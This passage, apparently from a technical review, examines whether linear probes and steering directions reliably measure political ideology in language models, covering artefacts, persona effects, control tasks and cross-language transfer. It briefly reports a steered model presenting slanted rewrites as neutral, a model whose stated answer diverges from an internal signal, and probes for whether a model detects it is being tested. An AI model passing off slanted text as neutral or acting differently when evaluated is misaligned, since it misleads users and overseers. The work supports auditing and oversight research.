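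In one task, Llama 2 had to say whether statements leaned liberal or conservative. GPT-4o-mini had written the 240 statements in the names of 40 lawmakers. Llama 2 labelled most of them conservative when Zhang steered it to the left, and most of them liberal when Zhang steered it to the right. Zhang compares this to a change in point of view, since more of the political spectrum lies to the right of someone who has moved left.

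The other models did not follow this pattern consistently. The table gives the correlation between steering strength and the average label. A negative number means the labels moved in the opposite direction to the steering, as in Llama 2.

| Model | 8 heads steered | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
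| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

Each correlation summarises only seven averages, one for each strength, so a figure near −1 shows a steady trend but not necessarily a large effect. Zhang's numerical coding of the labels would reverse all the signs, but the paper's written explanation and its chart of label changes agree with the reading above. Zhang suggests that Llama 3.1 merges its own position with its perception of bias, but that doesn't explain why the sign flips at 32 heads in Llama 3.1 and at 16 in Qwen. Because a direction's effect can reverse with the number of heads, it is a poor basis for predicting what a model will do.

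In a second task, each model answered as a liberal or a conservative and chose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Zhang left out the strongest steering settings because they often made the text unreadable. As a liberal, every model chose Biden almost regardless of steering. As a conservative, Llama 2 became more likely to choose Biden when Zhang steered it to the right, Llama 3.1 moved in the expected direction, and Qwen hardly moved.

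Zhang offers two explanations for the failure. Vote choice may depend on other representations, such as social identity, or training on human feedback may have made answers about elections resistant to change. A longer version of the work, Zhang's (2026) master's thesis *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, adds that the instruction to answer as a liberal or conservative may fix the model's political state too firmly for steering to override. Telling a model that it is a liberal also nearly determines its answer, which leaves little for steering to change. The failure is therefore weak evidence that voting uses a separate representation, though it shows that steering that works on one political task may not work on another.

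The third task, which Zhang ran only on Llama 2, was to rewrite the 240 statements neutrally. Steering the model left produced phrases such as "systemic oppression", and steering it right produced more conservative but less coherent text. This result should most concern a developer, because the model presented slanted text as neutral.

The thesis also applied a probe trained on politicians' names to pictures, using a model that processes both text and images. Across 550 official portraits of members of Congress, the probe's scores correlated with voting records at 0.54. Zhang acknowledges that the model may recognise the faces, and concludes that it represents identity, party and ideology partly along one direction. If so, the direction has a problem with discriminant validity, because a high score could mean that a text takes a conservative position or only that the model associates it with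 a Republican.

### One axis or four

Even a probe that responds only to political positions may be combining several constructs. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, give the example of France's National Front, which people usually call far right although it supports some left-leaning economic policies. They replace the single axis with four:

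- economic: equality or markets
- diplomatic: the globe or the nation
- civil: liberty or authority
- societal: progress or tradition

GPT-4o wrote left-leaning and right-leaning statements for each axis, based on 970 news headlines. The researchers then extracted directions from eight open models. Linear probes at the best layer for each axis correctly classified 92% to 96% of held-out statements, depending on the model.

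Probes trained on a single left-right axis did nearly as well on these statements as the four separate probes. But on new material from a political quiz and a media-bias exercise, the single-axis probe became less accurate while the four separate probes remained accurate, which is the study's best evidence that splitting the construct helps.

Its evidence from the directions is weaker. At layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, the directions for economic equality and civil authority had a correlation of 0.85, although one belongs to the left and the other to the right. By layer 28 the correlation was −0.17. Hu and colleagues describe this as a confusion of concepts that their method disentangles in deeper layers. But their method takes the main line of variation between paired statements, and they report that left and right statements almost overlap in early layers, so the main variation there may not be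 political. Nothing in the line itself marks which end is left, either, and choosing an end is unreliable when the two sides barely differ.

American lawmakers' positions on the economic and national axes are usually correlated, so a probe trained on their voting scores can't learn which axis matters. If it weighted the two equally, a text at −1 on the economic axis and 1 on the national axis would score 0, the same as a text at the centre of both.

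Hu and colleagues also steered the models. In one example, they used the logit lens, which treats a middle layer as if it were the last to show which word the model would produce from it. When they steered Mistral-7B to the right and asked about taxing the rich, the middle layers favoured "negative", but the last two favoured "subject", which could begin an answer such as "This is a subjective question". They conclude that a model's stated opinions don't always match its internal intentions. The example shows that late layers can stop a political signal from reaching the answer even when a probe could read it earlier. It doesn't show that an ordinary model hides a right-leaning state, because the researchers created this one themselves.

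### When the model changes its political role

All of these methods assume that a direction keeps its meaning from one conversation to the next. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) tested that assumption in *Persona Perspectives*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a one-sentence instruction to respond as an American liberal Democrat, an American conservative Republican or a helpful AI assistant, and compared these three conditions with giving no instruction.

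Under each condition, they recorded activations for 9,493 common words and built 33 axes from pairs of opposites. The good-bad axis, for example, is the average difference between the activations for words like "good" and those for words like "bad". They compared axes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for axes that point the same way, 0 for axes at right angles and −1 for axes that point in opposite directions.

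With no instruction, the liberal-conservative axis was roughly at right angles to the good-bad axis. Under the liberal persona, the liberal end pointed partly towards "good" (cosine 0.39, or about 67 degrees). Under the conservative persona, the conservative end did, and the liberal end pointed partly away from "good" (cosine −0.47, or about 118 degrees). The correlation between words' positions on the two axes followed the same pattern. Even the assistant instruction had a small effect, raising that correlation from 0.02 to 0.21.

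These changes resemble real differences in political language. The differences between Llama's two personas correlated at 0.67 with the differences between simple word models trained separately on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. The personas' geometry also predicted behaviour. When the researchers steered along one axis, the angles from the active persona predicted the side effects on ratings along another axis better (0.59 and 0.74) than the angles from the opposite persona did (0.44 and 0.57).

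Whether ideology has a single location under these conditions depends partly on which axis moved. The angle between two axes can change because either one has turned, so the change in angle alone can't show that the liberal-conservative axis moved. Kozlowski and colleagues get closer to an answer with probes for truth and morality that they trained without a persona and then left unchanged. On uncontroversial statements, the probes stayed accurate under both personas in nearly every case. On controversial claims that liberals tend to accept, one truth probe gave a median probability of 98% under the liberal persona, 86% with no instruction, and well below 50% under the conservative persona.

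The probes may fail when the model takes on a role. Or they may work but be misnamed, because they measure what the current speaker would accept as true. The model's answers give some support to the second interpretation, since what it affirmed and rejected also changed with the persona.

The same distinction applies to ideology. Kim and colleagues trained their probes on prompts for statements by named politicians, so the probes are most naturally described as measuring the leaning of the speaker the model is portraying. That leaning could have one location, with readings that should change whenever the speaker does. The model's own ideology would have to stay the same when the role changes, and no result here shows that it has one. The default assistant may be another role. Kozlowski and colleagues did not apply probes trained on voting scores to their personas, so it remains unknown whether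 those directions stay the same across personas. Until someone checks, an auditor should treat a reading as valid only for the instructions under which it was taken.

### How strong the evidence is, and for which models

| Study | Models | Decodable | Steering changes output | Causally used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Three 7B models | Yes, for politicians and news outlets | Yes, for essays, but not from late layers | Not tested |
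| Zhang | Three models of 7B or 8B | Relies on the same probing method | Yes for labelling and rewriting, inconsistent for voting | Not tested |
| Hu and colleagues | Eight models, 1B to 8B | Yes, for each of four axes | Yes, in the examples given | Not tested |
| Kozlowski and colleagues | Eight models, 4B to 70B | Yes, but relations to other concepts change with the persona | Yes, for word ratings | Suggestive, since geometry predicts side effects, but not tested directly |

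All of these models are far behind current frontier systems. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and most of the others have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Frontier systems also often reason at length or use tools before answering, while these experiments used short prompts and texts. Most of the political content comes from the United States, although Nourji (2026) has extended the probing method to the European Parliament.

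Larger models may be easier to read in one respect. Hu and colleagues found that left and right statements separated more clearly in an 8B model than in a 3B model of the same family. But the effect of personas did not disappear with size, as Kozlowski and colleagues found that political roles rearranged the axes in similar ways across all eight of their models, including the 70B model.

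## Probes that track sentiment, topic or wording instead

The probes in the ideology studies predict their labels well, but a probe can do that without using any political information. Suppose a researcher trains one on equal numbers of texts by two parties, A and B, and formal lists appear in 70% of A's texts and 30% of B's. A probe that uses only format assigns every text with a list to A and every other text to B. It classifies 70% of each party's texts correctly, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

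An auditor then applies the probe to a chatbot that explains tax deadlines and bread recipes in neat lists. None of the answers is partisan, but the probe scores every one of them as party A's. Researchers call a feature of the training data that misleads a probe in this way an artefact. (A format feature also contributed most to Tam's partisan score.)

Training a better probe on the same texts would not remove the problem. Suppose the new probe also reads political content, and that content and format vary independently within each party. The best possible prediction adds the two kinds of evidence:

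log-odds of party A = evidence from content + evidence from format

A list adds ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, to the probe's log-odds for party A, and the absence of a list subtracts the same amount. In a text about bread, the content contributes nothing, so the probe gives party A a probability of 70% if there is a list and 30% if there isn't. In a fiery speech on abortion, the content contributes so much that the format hardly matters. The artefact therefore causes the largest errors in neutral texts, which a bias audit most needs to score correctly.

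### Common artefacts

Format can mislead probes for other concepts too. Some researchers have trained probes to tell whether a model is facing a test or a real user. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) checked this kind of probe by rewriting prompts typical of real use in a benchmark layout, such as multiple choice. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten prompts as tests. Rewriting the prompts in a formal academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect. A researcher who suspected that the probe tracked formality, and so changed only the tone, would have missed its sensitivity to layout.

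An artefact can be as small as a punctuation mark. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) examined a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. One sparse autoencoder feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to full stops. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts in a space.

A probe that tracks topic or vocabulary is harder to spot because both are often related to the construct. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests, which flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A persuasion probe could likewise learn to score farewells as persuasion if the successful conversations in its training data tend to end with a goodbye.

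Names can also skew a probe's scores. Kim and colleagues' probes predicted voting scores from little more than a politician's name, so a senator's speech about a bridge may get a conservative score just because her name appears in it. Attaching the same speech to politicians from both parties would show how much of the score comes from the name.

Linear probes pick up sentiment (how positive or negative a text is) especially easily. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* found that a single direction captures most of it across a range of models. Ablating that direction removed 76% of a model's above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews. Ablating it only at the commas accounted for nearly half of this loss, because the model had stored a summary of the sentiment there. A probe that reads only a punctuation mark may therefore be picking up the tone of the whole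 sentence.

Suppose all the training texts date from one Democratic presidency, when Republicans had more to criticise. A probe that labels negative texts Republican would predict party fairly well on those texts. On texts from a Republican presidency, it would tend to swap the parties.

### Sentiment and ideology labels in news articles

In *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, Chatterjee (2026) studied how much sentiment affects ideology labels, using 9,830 articles from AllSides, an organisation whose experts rate news articles as left, centre or right. Chatterjee compared the experts' labels with those of three language models: GPT-4o-mini, a version of it fine-tuned (trained further) on the experts' labels, and Llama 3.3 70B.

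Llama also scored each article's sentiment towards the people and ideas it mentioned, from −1 to 1, and the study added up these scores by topic. To separate sentiment from subject matter, Chatterjee used double machine learning. One statistical model predicts an article's ideology label from its topics, and another predicts its sentiment from those topics. The method then tests whether the part of the sentiment that topics don't explain predicts the part of the label that topics don't explain.

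The table gives the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in sentiment towards a topic, with sentiment towards the other topics held fixed. Left counts as 0, centre as 1 and right as 2, so 0.043 is about 4% of the distance from one category to the next. An asterisk marks estimates whose 95% confidence interval includes zero.

| Topic | Human experts | GPT-4o-mini | Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
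|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 0.043 | 0.086 | 0.045 | 0.106 |
| Republican Party | 0.037 | 0.046 | 0.028 | 0.050 |
| Healthcare | −0.029 | −0.032 | −0.031 | −0.042 |
| Barack Obama | −0.038 | −0.049 | −0.038 | −0.057 |
| Hillary Clinton | −0.044 | −0.060 | −0.048 | −0.063 |
| Democratic Party | −0.046 | −0.054 | −0.047 | −0.051 |
| Joe Biden | −0.014* | −0.024 | −0.022 | −0.029 |
| Elections | −0.007* | −0.005* | −0.013* | 0.003* |

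The effects are small. If an article is one standard deviation warmer than average towards Trump and the Republican Party, and one standard deviation colder towards Obama, Clinton and the Democratic Party, the human estimates together imply a shift of about a fifth of a category in its label. Sentiment about elections in general had no clear effect on any labeller, even though elections were the largest topic.

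General positivity is therefore a poor proxy for ideology, because praise for Trump and praise for Obama suggest opposite labels. It helps a probe predict the label only when the training texts praise or blame one side more than the other, as in the one-presidency example. Sentiment towards particular politicians or parties is different, because many people would count hostility to the Democratic Party as part of what makes a text conservative.

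The language models' labels are more strongly associated with this sentiment than the human labels are. Chatterjee describes the association as inflated two- to threefold, but that is true only for Trump. For the other five topics where all four labellers show a clear effect, the estimates for the models without fine-tuning are 1.1 to 1.5 times the human ones. Checking agreement with the experts doesn't reveal the problem, since Llama matched their labels better than the original GPT-4o-mini did and still gave Trump sentiment a larger role. A probe trained on Llama's labels would therefore be more likely to learn sentiment than one trained on the experts' labels.

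The causal claim in the title depends on strong assumptions. Chatterjee did not change the sentiment of any article, and the analysis doesn't account for which outlet published each one. A right-wing outlet may praise Trump and also argue for conservative policies, and the experts may be responding to the policies. The sentiment scores came from the same Llama model that supplied one set of ideology labels, and no human checked them. Shared errors could therefore have inflated the effects estimated with those labels.

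### Remedies and their limits

Researchers have several ways to check for artefacts. The table shows how each would treat the probe that reads only format.

| Check | What the researcher does | Result for the format-only probe | Exposes the artefact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | Tries the probe on new texts from the same source | 70% correct | No |
| Random labels | Trains a second probe on random party labels | 50% on random labels, 20 points lower | No |
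| Shuffling within format | Shuffles the real labels among texts with lists, and separately among texts without | 70% on shuffled labels, no difference | Yes |
| Matched pairs | Presents every political position in both formats | 50% correct | Yes |
| Held-out topics | Trains on some policy areas and tests on others | 70% correct, if the parties' habits stay the same | No |
| Removing the correlate | Takes the format information out of the activations | 50% correct, if the removal is complete | Yes |
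| Text baseline | Trains a classifier on formatting alone | 70% correct, the same as the probe | Yes |

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the idea of training a second probe on meaningless labels. They wanted to know whether an accurate probe reveals something in the activations or has just learned the task. Their probes identified parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can succeed at this task only by memorising each word's tag.

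Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control its selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so its slightly higher accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. An equivalent control for ideology would assign each politician a random party and use it for all of that politician's texts. A probe that then did well on new texts by the same politicians would be recognising individuals.

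In the format example, formatting is present in the activations and predicts party, so the probe beats its random-label control by 20 points without detecting anything political. Barez and colleagues' claim that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property" is therefore too strong.

Shuffling labels only within each format fixes this, because the control labels keep the artefact. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used this approach for probes that predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers shuffled labels among states at the same position, and all 50 of the main probes still beat their controls, by an average AUROC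 difference of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other. The method works only for artefacts the researcher has already thought of.

Selectivity can also mislead in the other direction. According to *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), the original control task compares oddly with real language, because it requires a word such as "love" to be always a noun or always a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that prompts the model for answers reached 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. That gap made it the least selective method in the study, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite.

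Matched pairs control for an artefact before training by varying the construct and keeping everything else the same. For example, a pair might contain one list of arguments for higher taxes and one for lower taxes. This worked in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, where probes trained on prompts with balanced formats classified the rewritten prompts correctly. But even these probes failed to flag prompts from two safety benchmarks as tests. Pairs for ideology are also hard to write, since changing "gun rights" to "gun safety" changes the vocabulary along with the position. If a language model writes the pairs, it may add its own stylistic patterns.

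A dataset may not need perfect balance. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences and controlled how often two concepts, such as positive sentiment and a scientific subject, occurred together. The probes' scores matched the true concepts about equally well until the correlation between the concepts passed 0.5. The correlation between lists and party in the format example is 0.4, below that threshold. This is only partly reassuring, because the concepts in the generated sentences were easy to read. Ideology is usually less obvious, so using format would improve a probe's accuracy more.

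Testing a probe on held-out topics can reveal that it depends on subject matter. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports a similar test of probes that rate how well people write in a language they are learning. On texts from familiar collections, the probes beat a baseline by 0.141 on a measure of agreement with the assigned ratings. On texts from new collections, the margin was only 0.043, which the paper attributes to cues such as language and topic. However, a drop does not always mean the probe is flawed, since a single left-right label may combine several constructs.

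To remove a suspected correlate, a researcher can ablate its direction and retrain the probe. Complete removal is difficult. After researchers ablated a model's main sentiment direction, about a quarter of its above-chance accuracy on film reviews remained. Removal can also go too far, because removing all sentiment would remove hostility to the Democratic Party along with general negativity.

Kantamneni and colleagues tried removing suspect features from probes that used eight sparse autoencoder features each. A language model ranked the features by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. In two of the three tasks, keeping only the top-ranked feature improved AUROC on altered texts, by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the losses the alterations had caused.

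A text baseline is a classifier trained on words or formatting, without access to the model's activations. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that it detects anything beyond those features. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* shows how much this comparison depends on the test prompts. Its probes clearly outperformed the word baseline on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but lost much of that advantage on an independent set. Even a large advantage would show only that the probe uses something other than the words in the baseline, which could still be party reputation, for example.

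### Why a probe's weights can mislead

A probe can pass all these checks and still have weights that are a poor guide to how the model encodes the construct. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained this for researchers who decode brain recordings. Their simplest example also works for a language model with two activations:

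x₁ = ideology + formality

x₂ = formality

Subtracting the second activation from the first recovers ideology exactly, so the ideal probe has the weights w = (1, −1). The second activation contains nothing about ideology, but its weight is equally large in magnitude because the probe uses it to cancel out the formality in the first activation. An auditor who saw the large weight and concluded that the probe confuses formality with ideology would be wrong, because the weight prevents that confusion.

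To find the encoding, one has to ask how the activations change when ideology rises by 1 and formality stays the same. The first rises by 1 and the second doesn't move, so the pattern is (1, 0). A researcher can estimate this pattern from the weights by multiplying them by Σ, the covariance matrix of the activations. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* gives the formula as:

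a = Σw

Suppose ideology has a variance of 1, formality has a variance of 4, and the two are independent. The covariance matrix then has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 4), and

a = (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0)

Steering with probe weights, as Kim and colleagues did, can change something that the probe correctly ignores. In this example, adding the pattern (1, 0) raises ideology by 1 and leaves formality unchanged. Adding the weights (1, −1) instead lowers formality by 1 and raises ideology by 2, because the first activation rises by 1 despite the drop in formality.

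The correction can't remove a misleading correlation in the training data. If conservative texts in the sample are more formal, with a covariance of 0.5 between conservatism and formality, the same calculation gives (1.5, 0.5), so formality looks like part of how the model encodes ideology. A difference of means has the same weakness, because it includes everything that differs between the two groups of texts.

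### Whether separate features stay separate

A feature that responds to only one concept can still change several when a researcher steers with it. Mueller and colleagues tested this in two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They labelled more than 380,000 generated sentences for active or passive voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most sparse autoencoder features tracked only one of these concepts, though capturing a concept fully usually took about ten features.

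The researchers then steered the model with the feature that correlated best with each concept, and measured the changes with probes on the model's last layer. They divided the intended change by the sum of the changes in unrelated concepts. They also call this ratio selectivity, but it is unrelated to control tasks. In Gemma, the average ratio ranged from 0.25 to 0.67, depending on the type of autoencoder and its training data. At 0.25, the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. Some individual features did better, up to 0.85.

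The features had side effects but didn't interfere with each other. When the researchers steered with two at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. So showing that two features don't interact doesn't show that each affects only its own concept. A "conservative" feature that doesn't activate on liberal texts could still make a text angrier when an auditor increases its activation.

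The experiment used artificial sentences and strong pushes, at five times a feature's highest normal activation. It also measured effects with probes instead of examining what the models wrote, so it doesn't show how many of the side effects a reader would notice.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) ablated single features in models from the GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families and recorded whether the answer to a prompt such as "In Turkey, people commonly speak" became more or less likely. When an ablation had an effect, predictions based on probes got the direction right only 17% to 35% of the time. One reason is that a probe reading only the last token predicts no change when the ablated feature is active only on earlier tokens.

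Gradients measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the activations, and predictions based on them were right in 91% to 97% of cases. An auditor with the model's weights can calculate gradients with little computation, so they could be used to screen features before claiming that the model relies on one. Nobody has yet shown that gradients work as well for ideology or manipulation as for these short completions.

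### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary probes

Researchers can try to avoid artefacts by building probes on sparse autoencoder features, because they can read the features' descriptions and leave out the irrelevant ones. Kantamneni and colleagues compared such probes with ordinary ones on 113 classification tasks, mostly in Gemma-2-9B, and the feature-based probes did better on only 2.2% of the datasets. They had no overall advantage with very few examples or unbalanced classes, and did worse than logistic regression when some of the labels were wrong.

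When the feature-based probes used every token instead of only the last, their win rate rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes also used every token.

The feature-based probes also often performed worse on unfamiliar texts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations of those sentences, its AUROC fell to 0.64, because it responded to the English phrase rather than the idea. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate this limitation.

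Readable features helped the researchers discover that full stops revealed which texts were AI-written, but an ordinary probe could have shown them this too. When they ran one on 2.8 million tokens of general text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. Anyone with a probe for a social construct can run the same check without first guessing what the artefact might be.

A single feature did outperform the ordinary probe in one case where the labels were doubtful. The task was to judge whether sentences were grammatical, and the majority vote of three large language models differed from about 25% of the dataset's labels. On those sentences, the feature matched the vote more often than the probe did, perhaps because the probe had learned some of the mistakes in its training labels. But this is only one dataset, and the vote may itself be wrong, since native English speakers in an earlier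 check disagreed with just 13% of the labels.

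## Transfer across languages and political cultures

Kim and colleagues found their directions with English prompts about American politicians. An overseer in Kenya or Poland may want to use such a direction on a chatbot that answers in Swahili or Polish. Whether that works depends first on how the construct changes from one language and political culture to another.

A social construct may stay the same across languages. For example, a Polish translation of "the government should tax the rich more" expresses the same position on redistribution as the English sentence.

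The same word may name different constructs in different political cultures. Americans who call a politician "liberal" usually mean left of centre, but Australia's Liberal Party is the country's main centre-right party. A probe trained on the American meaning might place that party's speeches near the conservative end of its scale. This would be correct under the American meaning but confusing to an Australian reading the result.

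A construct may also have no counterpart in another political culture. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compares models with the parties in three national parliaments. The Spanish parties include one left-wing and one centrist party that both support Catalan nationalism, which a score based on votes in the US Congress does not measure.

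### What measurement invariance requires

Survey researchers face the same problem when they compare countries. If Finns agree more than Italians that obeying all the laws is important, they may value obedience more, or the Finnish wording may be easier to agree with. A questionnaire has measurement invariance when it measures the same construct in the same way in every group. The usual test starts from a simple model of each answer, which *Education and Attitudes Toward Migration in a Cross Country Perspective* applies to eighteen European countries:

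answer = intercept + loading × construct + error

The loading is how much the answer changes when the construct rises by one unit. The intercept is the expected answer from a person who scores zero on the construct. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes three levels of invariance. The last column of the table applies each level to a probe.

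| Level | What must match across groups | What researchers can then compare | What it would mean for a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong to which construct | The structure only | The construct is decodable in both languages |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How strongly the construct goes with other things | A one-point gap in scores means the same gap in position |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Group averages | The same score means the same position, so zero and any alarm threshold keep their meaning |

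Suppose a probe's English scores equal the true position of a text, from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative), and its Spanish scores are always 0.3 too high. Metric invariance holds, so an auditor can tell which of two Spanish texts is more conservative, and by how much. But scalar invariance fails, and a neutral Spanish chatbot would look conservative. Now suppose that Swahili scores follow this rule:

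score = 0.3 + 0.5 × position

Here metric invariance fails too. A clearly liberal text at −0.6 would score 0, and the auditor would call it neutral.

Nobody can observe the true positions, so researchers ask several questions about each construct and check whether the answers vary together. An auditor could likewise score texts on tax, immigration and policing separately. If only the immigration scores jumped in Spanish, their intercept would be the likely cause. If all three rose together, the auditor couldn't tell a fault in the probe from a real difference in the texts, and would need texts that experts from both countries had placed on the scale independently.

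Even questionnaires written for people often fail these tests. Cieciuch and colleagues describe a 21-question values scale in the European Social Survey that reached metric but not scalar invariance, so comparing countries' averages may be meaningless. A longer version covers 19 values and reached scalar invariance for 10 of those values across eight countries. All 19 passed a looser test that allows small differences between countries as long as they average out to zero. However, the participants were volunteers, and in some countries they were mostly young adults.

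The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures five values: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Researchers who study morality in language models often borrow these categories. According to the review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a study of 27 countries could not fit the five-value model, and a comparison of Iran with the United States did not support invariance, the assumption that the questionnaire measures the same values in the same way in both countries. *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale* attributes the 27-country failure mostly to correlations between the values that were too high for the data to support five separate ones. A revised questionnaire with six values has done better in 19 countries. A probe trained on the older categories inherits their problems, in addition to any introduced by translating prompts.

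### Probes for the European Parliament

In a Brown University thesis, *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Nourji (2026) applied the American probing method to the European Parliament. The sample was 695 members from 15 countries who served between July 1999 and May 2004. The political scientists Hix, Noury and Roland had already scored these members by applying NOMINATE to the parliament's recorded votes. Nourji used their first dimension, which runs from left to right, as the label. Their second dimension measures support for European integration, which has no counterpart in Congress.

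The prompts were in English and asked for a statement by a named "politician in the European Parliament". Nourji trained new probes on these members instead of reusing the American ones. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores for politicians left out of training, using the best head in each model.

| Condition | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
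| US Congress, 2019–2021 | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| Three US Congresses, 1999–2005 | 0.828 to 0.839 | 0.866 to 0.874 | 0.798 to 0.813 |
| European Parliament, 1999–2004 | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |
| Reversing the letters of US politicians' names | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |

Probes can decode left-right position in the European Parliament, but much less well than in Congress. The age of the data doesn't explain the gap, since probes did almost as well on Congresses from the same years as on the recent one. The European probes also generalised worse. Their correlations were 0.075 to 0.169 lower for politicians outside the training set than for those in it, compared with a drop of 0.010 to 0.023 for the 2019–2021 Congress.

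Nourji offers several explanations without choosing between them. English training text probably mentions members of the European Parliament less often than members of Congress, and much of the writing about them is in other languages. The European left-right axis may also differ somewhat from the American one. An overseer would need to know which explanation is right. If the only problem is that the models don't recognise the names, a probe might still work on speeches that state a position, but recognising the names wouldn't help if the axis differs. Testing the probes on anonymous speeches would be one way to find out.

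### What the name-reversal control shows

The test in the last row of the table used a prompt to reverse the characters in a name and output only the result. The prompt did not identify the name as a politician's. Probes trained on those activations still predicted the voting scores at 0.68 to 0.77.

The American results therefore don't depend on the model preparing a political statement. A politician's name is enough to activate information that correlates with how that person votes. That information may be little more than party, which alone could give a correlation of about 0.87. The results still show that the model has learned to associate politicians with their politics, but a monitor using such a probe could flag a word puzzle because it contains a senator's name.

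The correlations are 0.083 to 0.199 lower in the control than in the main experiment. Some of that difference may come from the political request, as Nourji suggests, but the prompts also differ in wording and in where they end, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of the request.

The control also did better than the European probes in all three models, though only slightly in Llama 3.1. Nourji didn't run it on European names, so nobody knows how much of the European result comes from name recognition. European names also hint at nationality. If one country's members leaned right as a group, a probe that detected only names typical of that country would get some of the ranking correct. Nourji calls for analyses that control for party and country.

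### Shared heads and shared directions

Nourji also ranked every attention head by how well it predicted the label, then compared the rankings. The ranking for Congress correlated with the ranking for the European Parliament at 0.85 in Llama 2, 0.92 in Llama 3.1 and 0.88 in Qwen. Rankings for different Congresses correlated at 0.95 to 0.99. The political rankings correlated with the name-reversal ranking at only 0.48 to 0.62, and shuffled labels gave correlations below 0.25. Nourji concludes that the models use a partly shared structure for politics in both legislatures.

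The heads can be the same while the directions are different. Suppose a head produces two numbers, and the first varies with American ideology while the second varies with European ideology. The head would rank near the top for both, with these weights:

w (US) = (1, 0)

w (Europe) = (0, 1)

An auditor could then learn nothing about European politicians from the American probe. A real head has 128 numbers, which leaves plenty of room for separate directions.

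The rankings may also be similar because both political prompts end with "In [year], [name] said that", while the name-reversal prompt ends differently. Heads that bring facts about a named person to the end of that phrase might rank highly for any such fact, including age or nationality. Predicting politicians' birth years from the same prompts would test this.

Nourji never ran the simple experiment of applying a direction trained on Congress to the European activations. If that direction ranked European members about as well as the new probes did, it would be good evidence of a shared axis. Comparing its average score for European centrists with its average for American moderates would then show whether the zero point also transfers.

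### Training in one language and testing in another

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) applied directions across languages in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*. They covered seven concepts, including fairness, deontology (duty-based ethics) and utilitarianism, in 16 languages. For each concept and language, they computed a direction as the difference of means between positive and negative texts, then tested it on new pairs. A direction succeeded on a pair if the positive text scored higher along it.

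A transfer counted as successful if a borrowed direction did at least as well as the target language's own. In the 7B versions of Llama 2 and Qwen, this happened mostly from languages with a lot of training data to languages with less. In BLOOMZ, which was trained on a more balanced mix of languages, it happened in both directions except for the languages with the least data. These results are encouraging for an overseer who has only an English direction, although the models are now old.

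However, the pair test can't detect a shift in the intercept. Adding 0.3 to every Swahili score doesn't change whether the positive text outscores the negative one in any pair, so the results don't show that an alarm threshold set in English would work in Swahili. The study also used Google Translate to produce all the non-English texts from English originals, so it mainly tests a change of language. Xu and colleagues set cultural differences aside and note that some cultures think of duty mainly as individual responsibility and others as social obligation.

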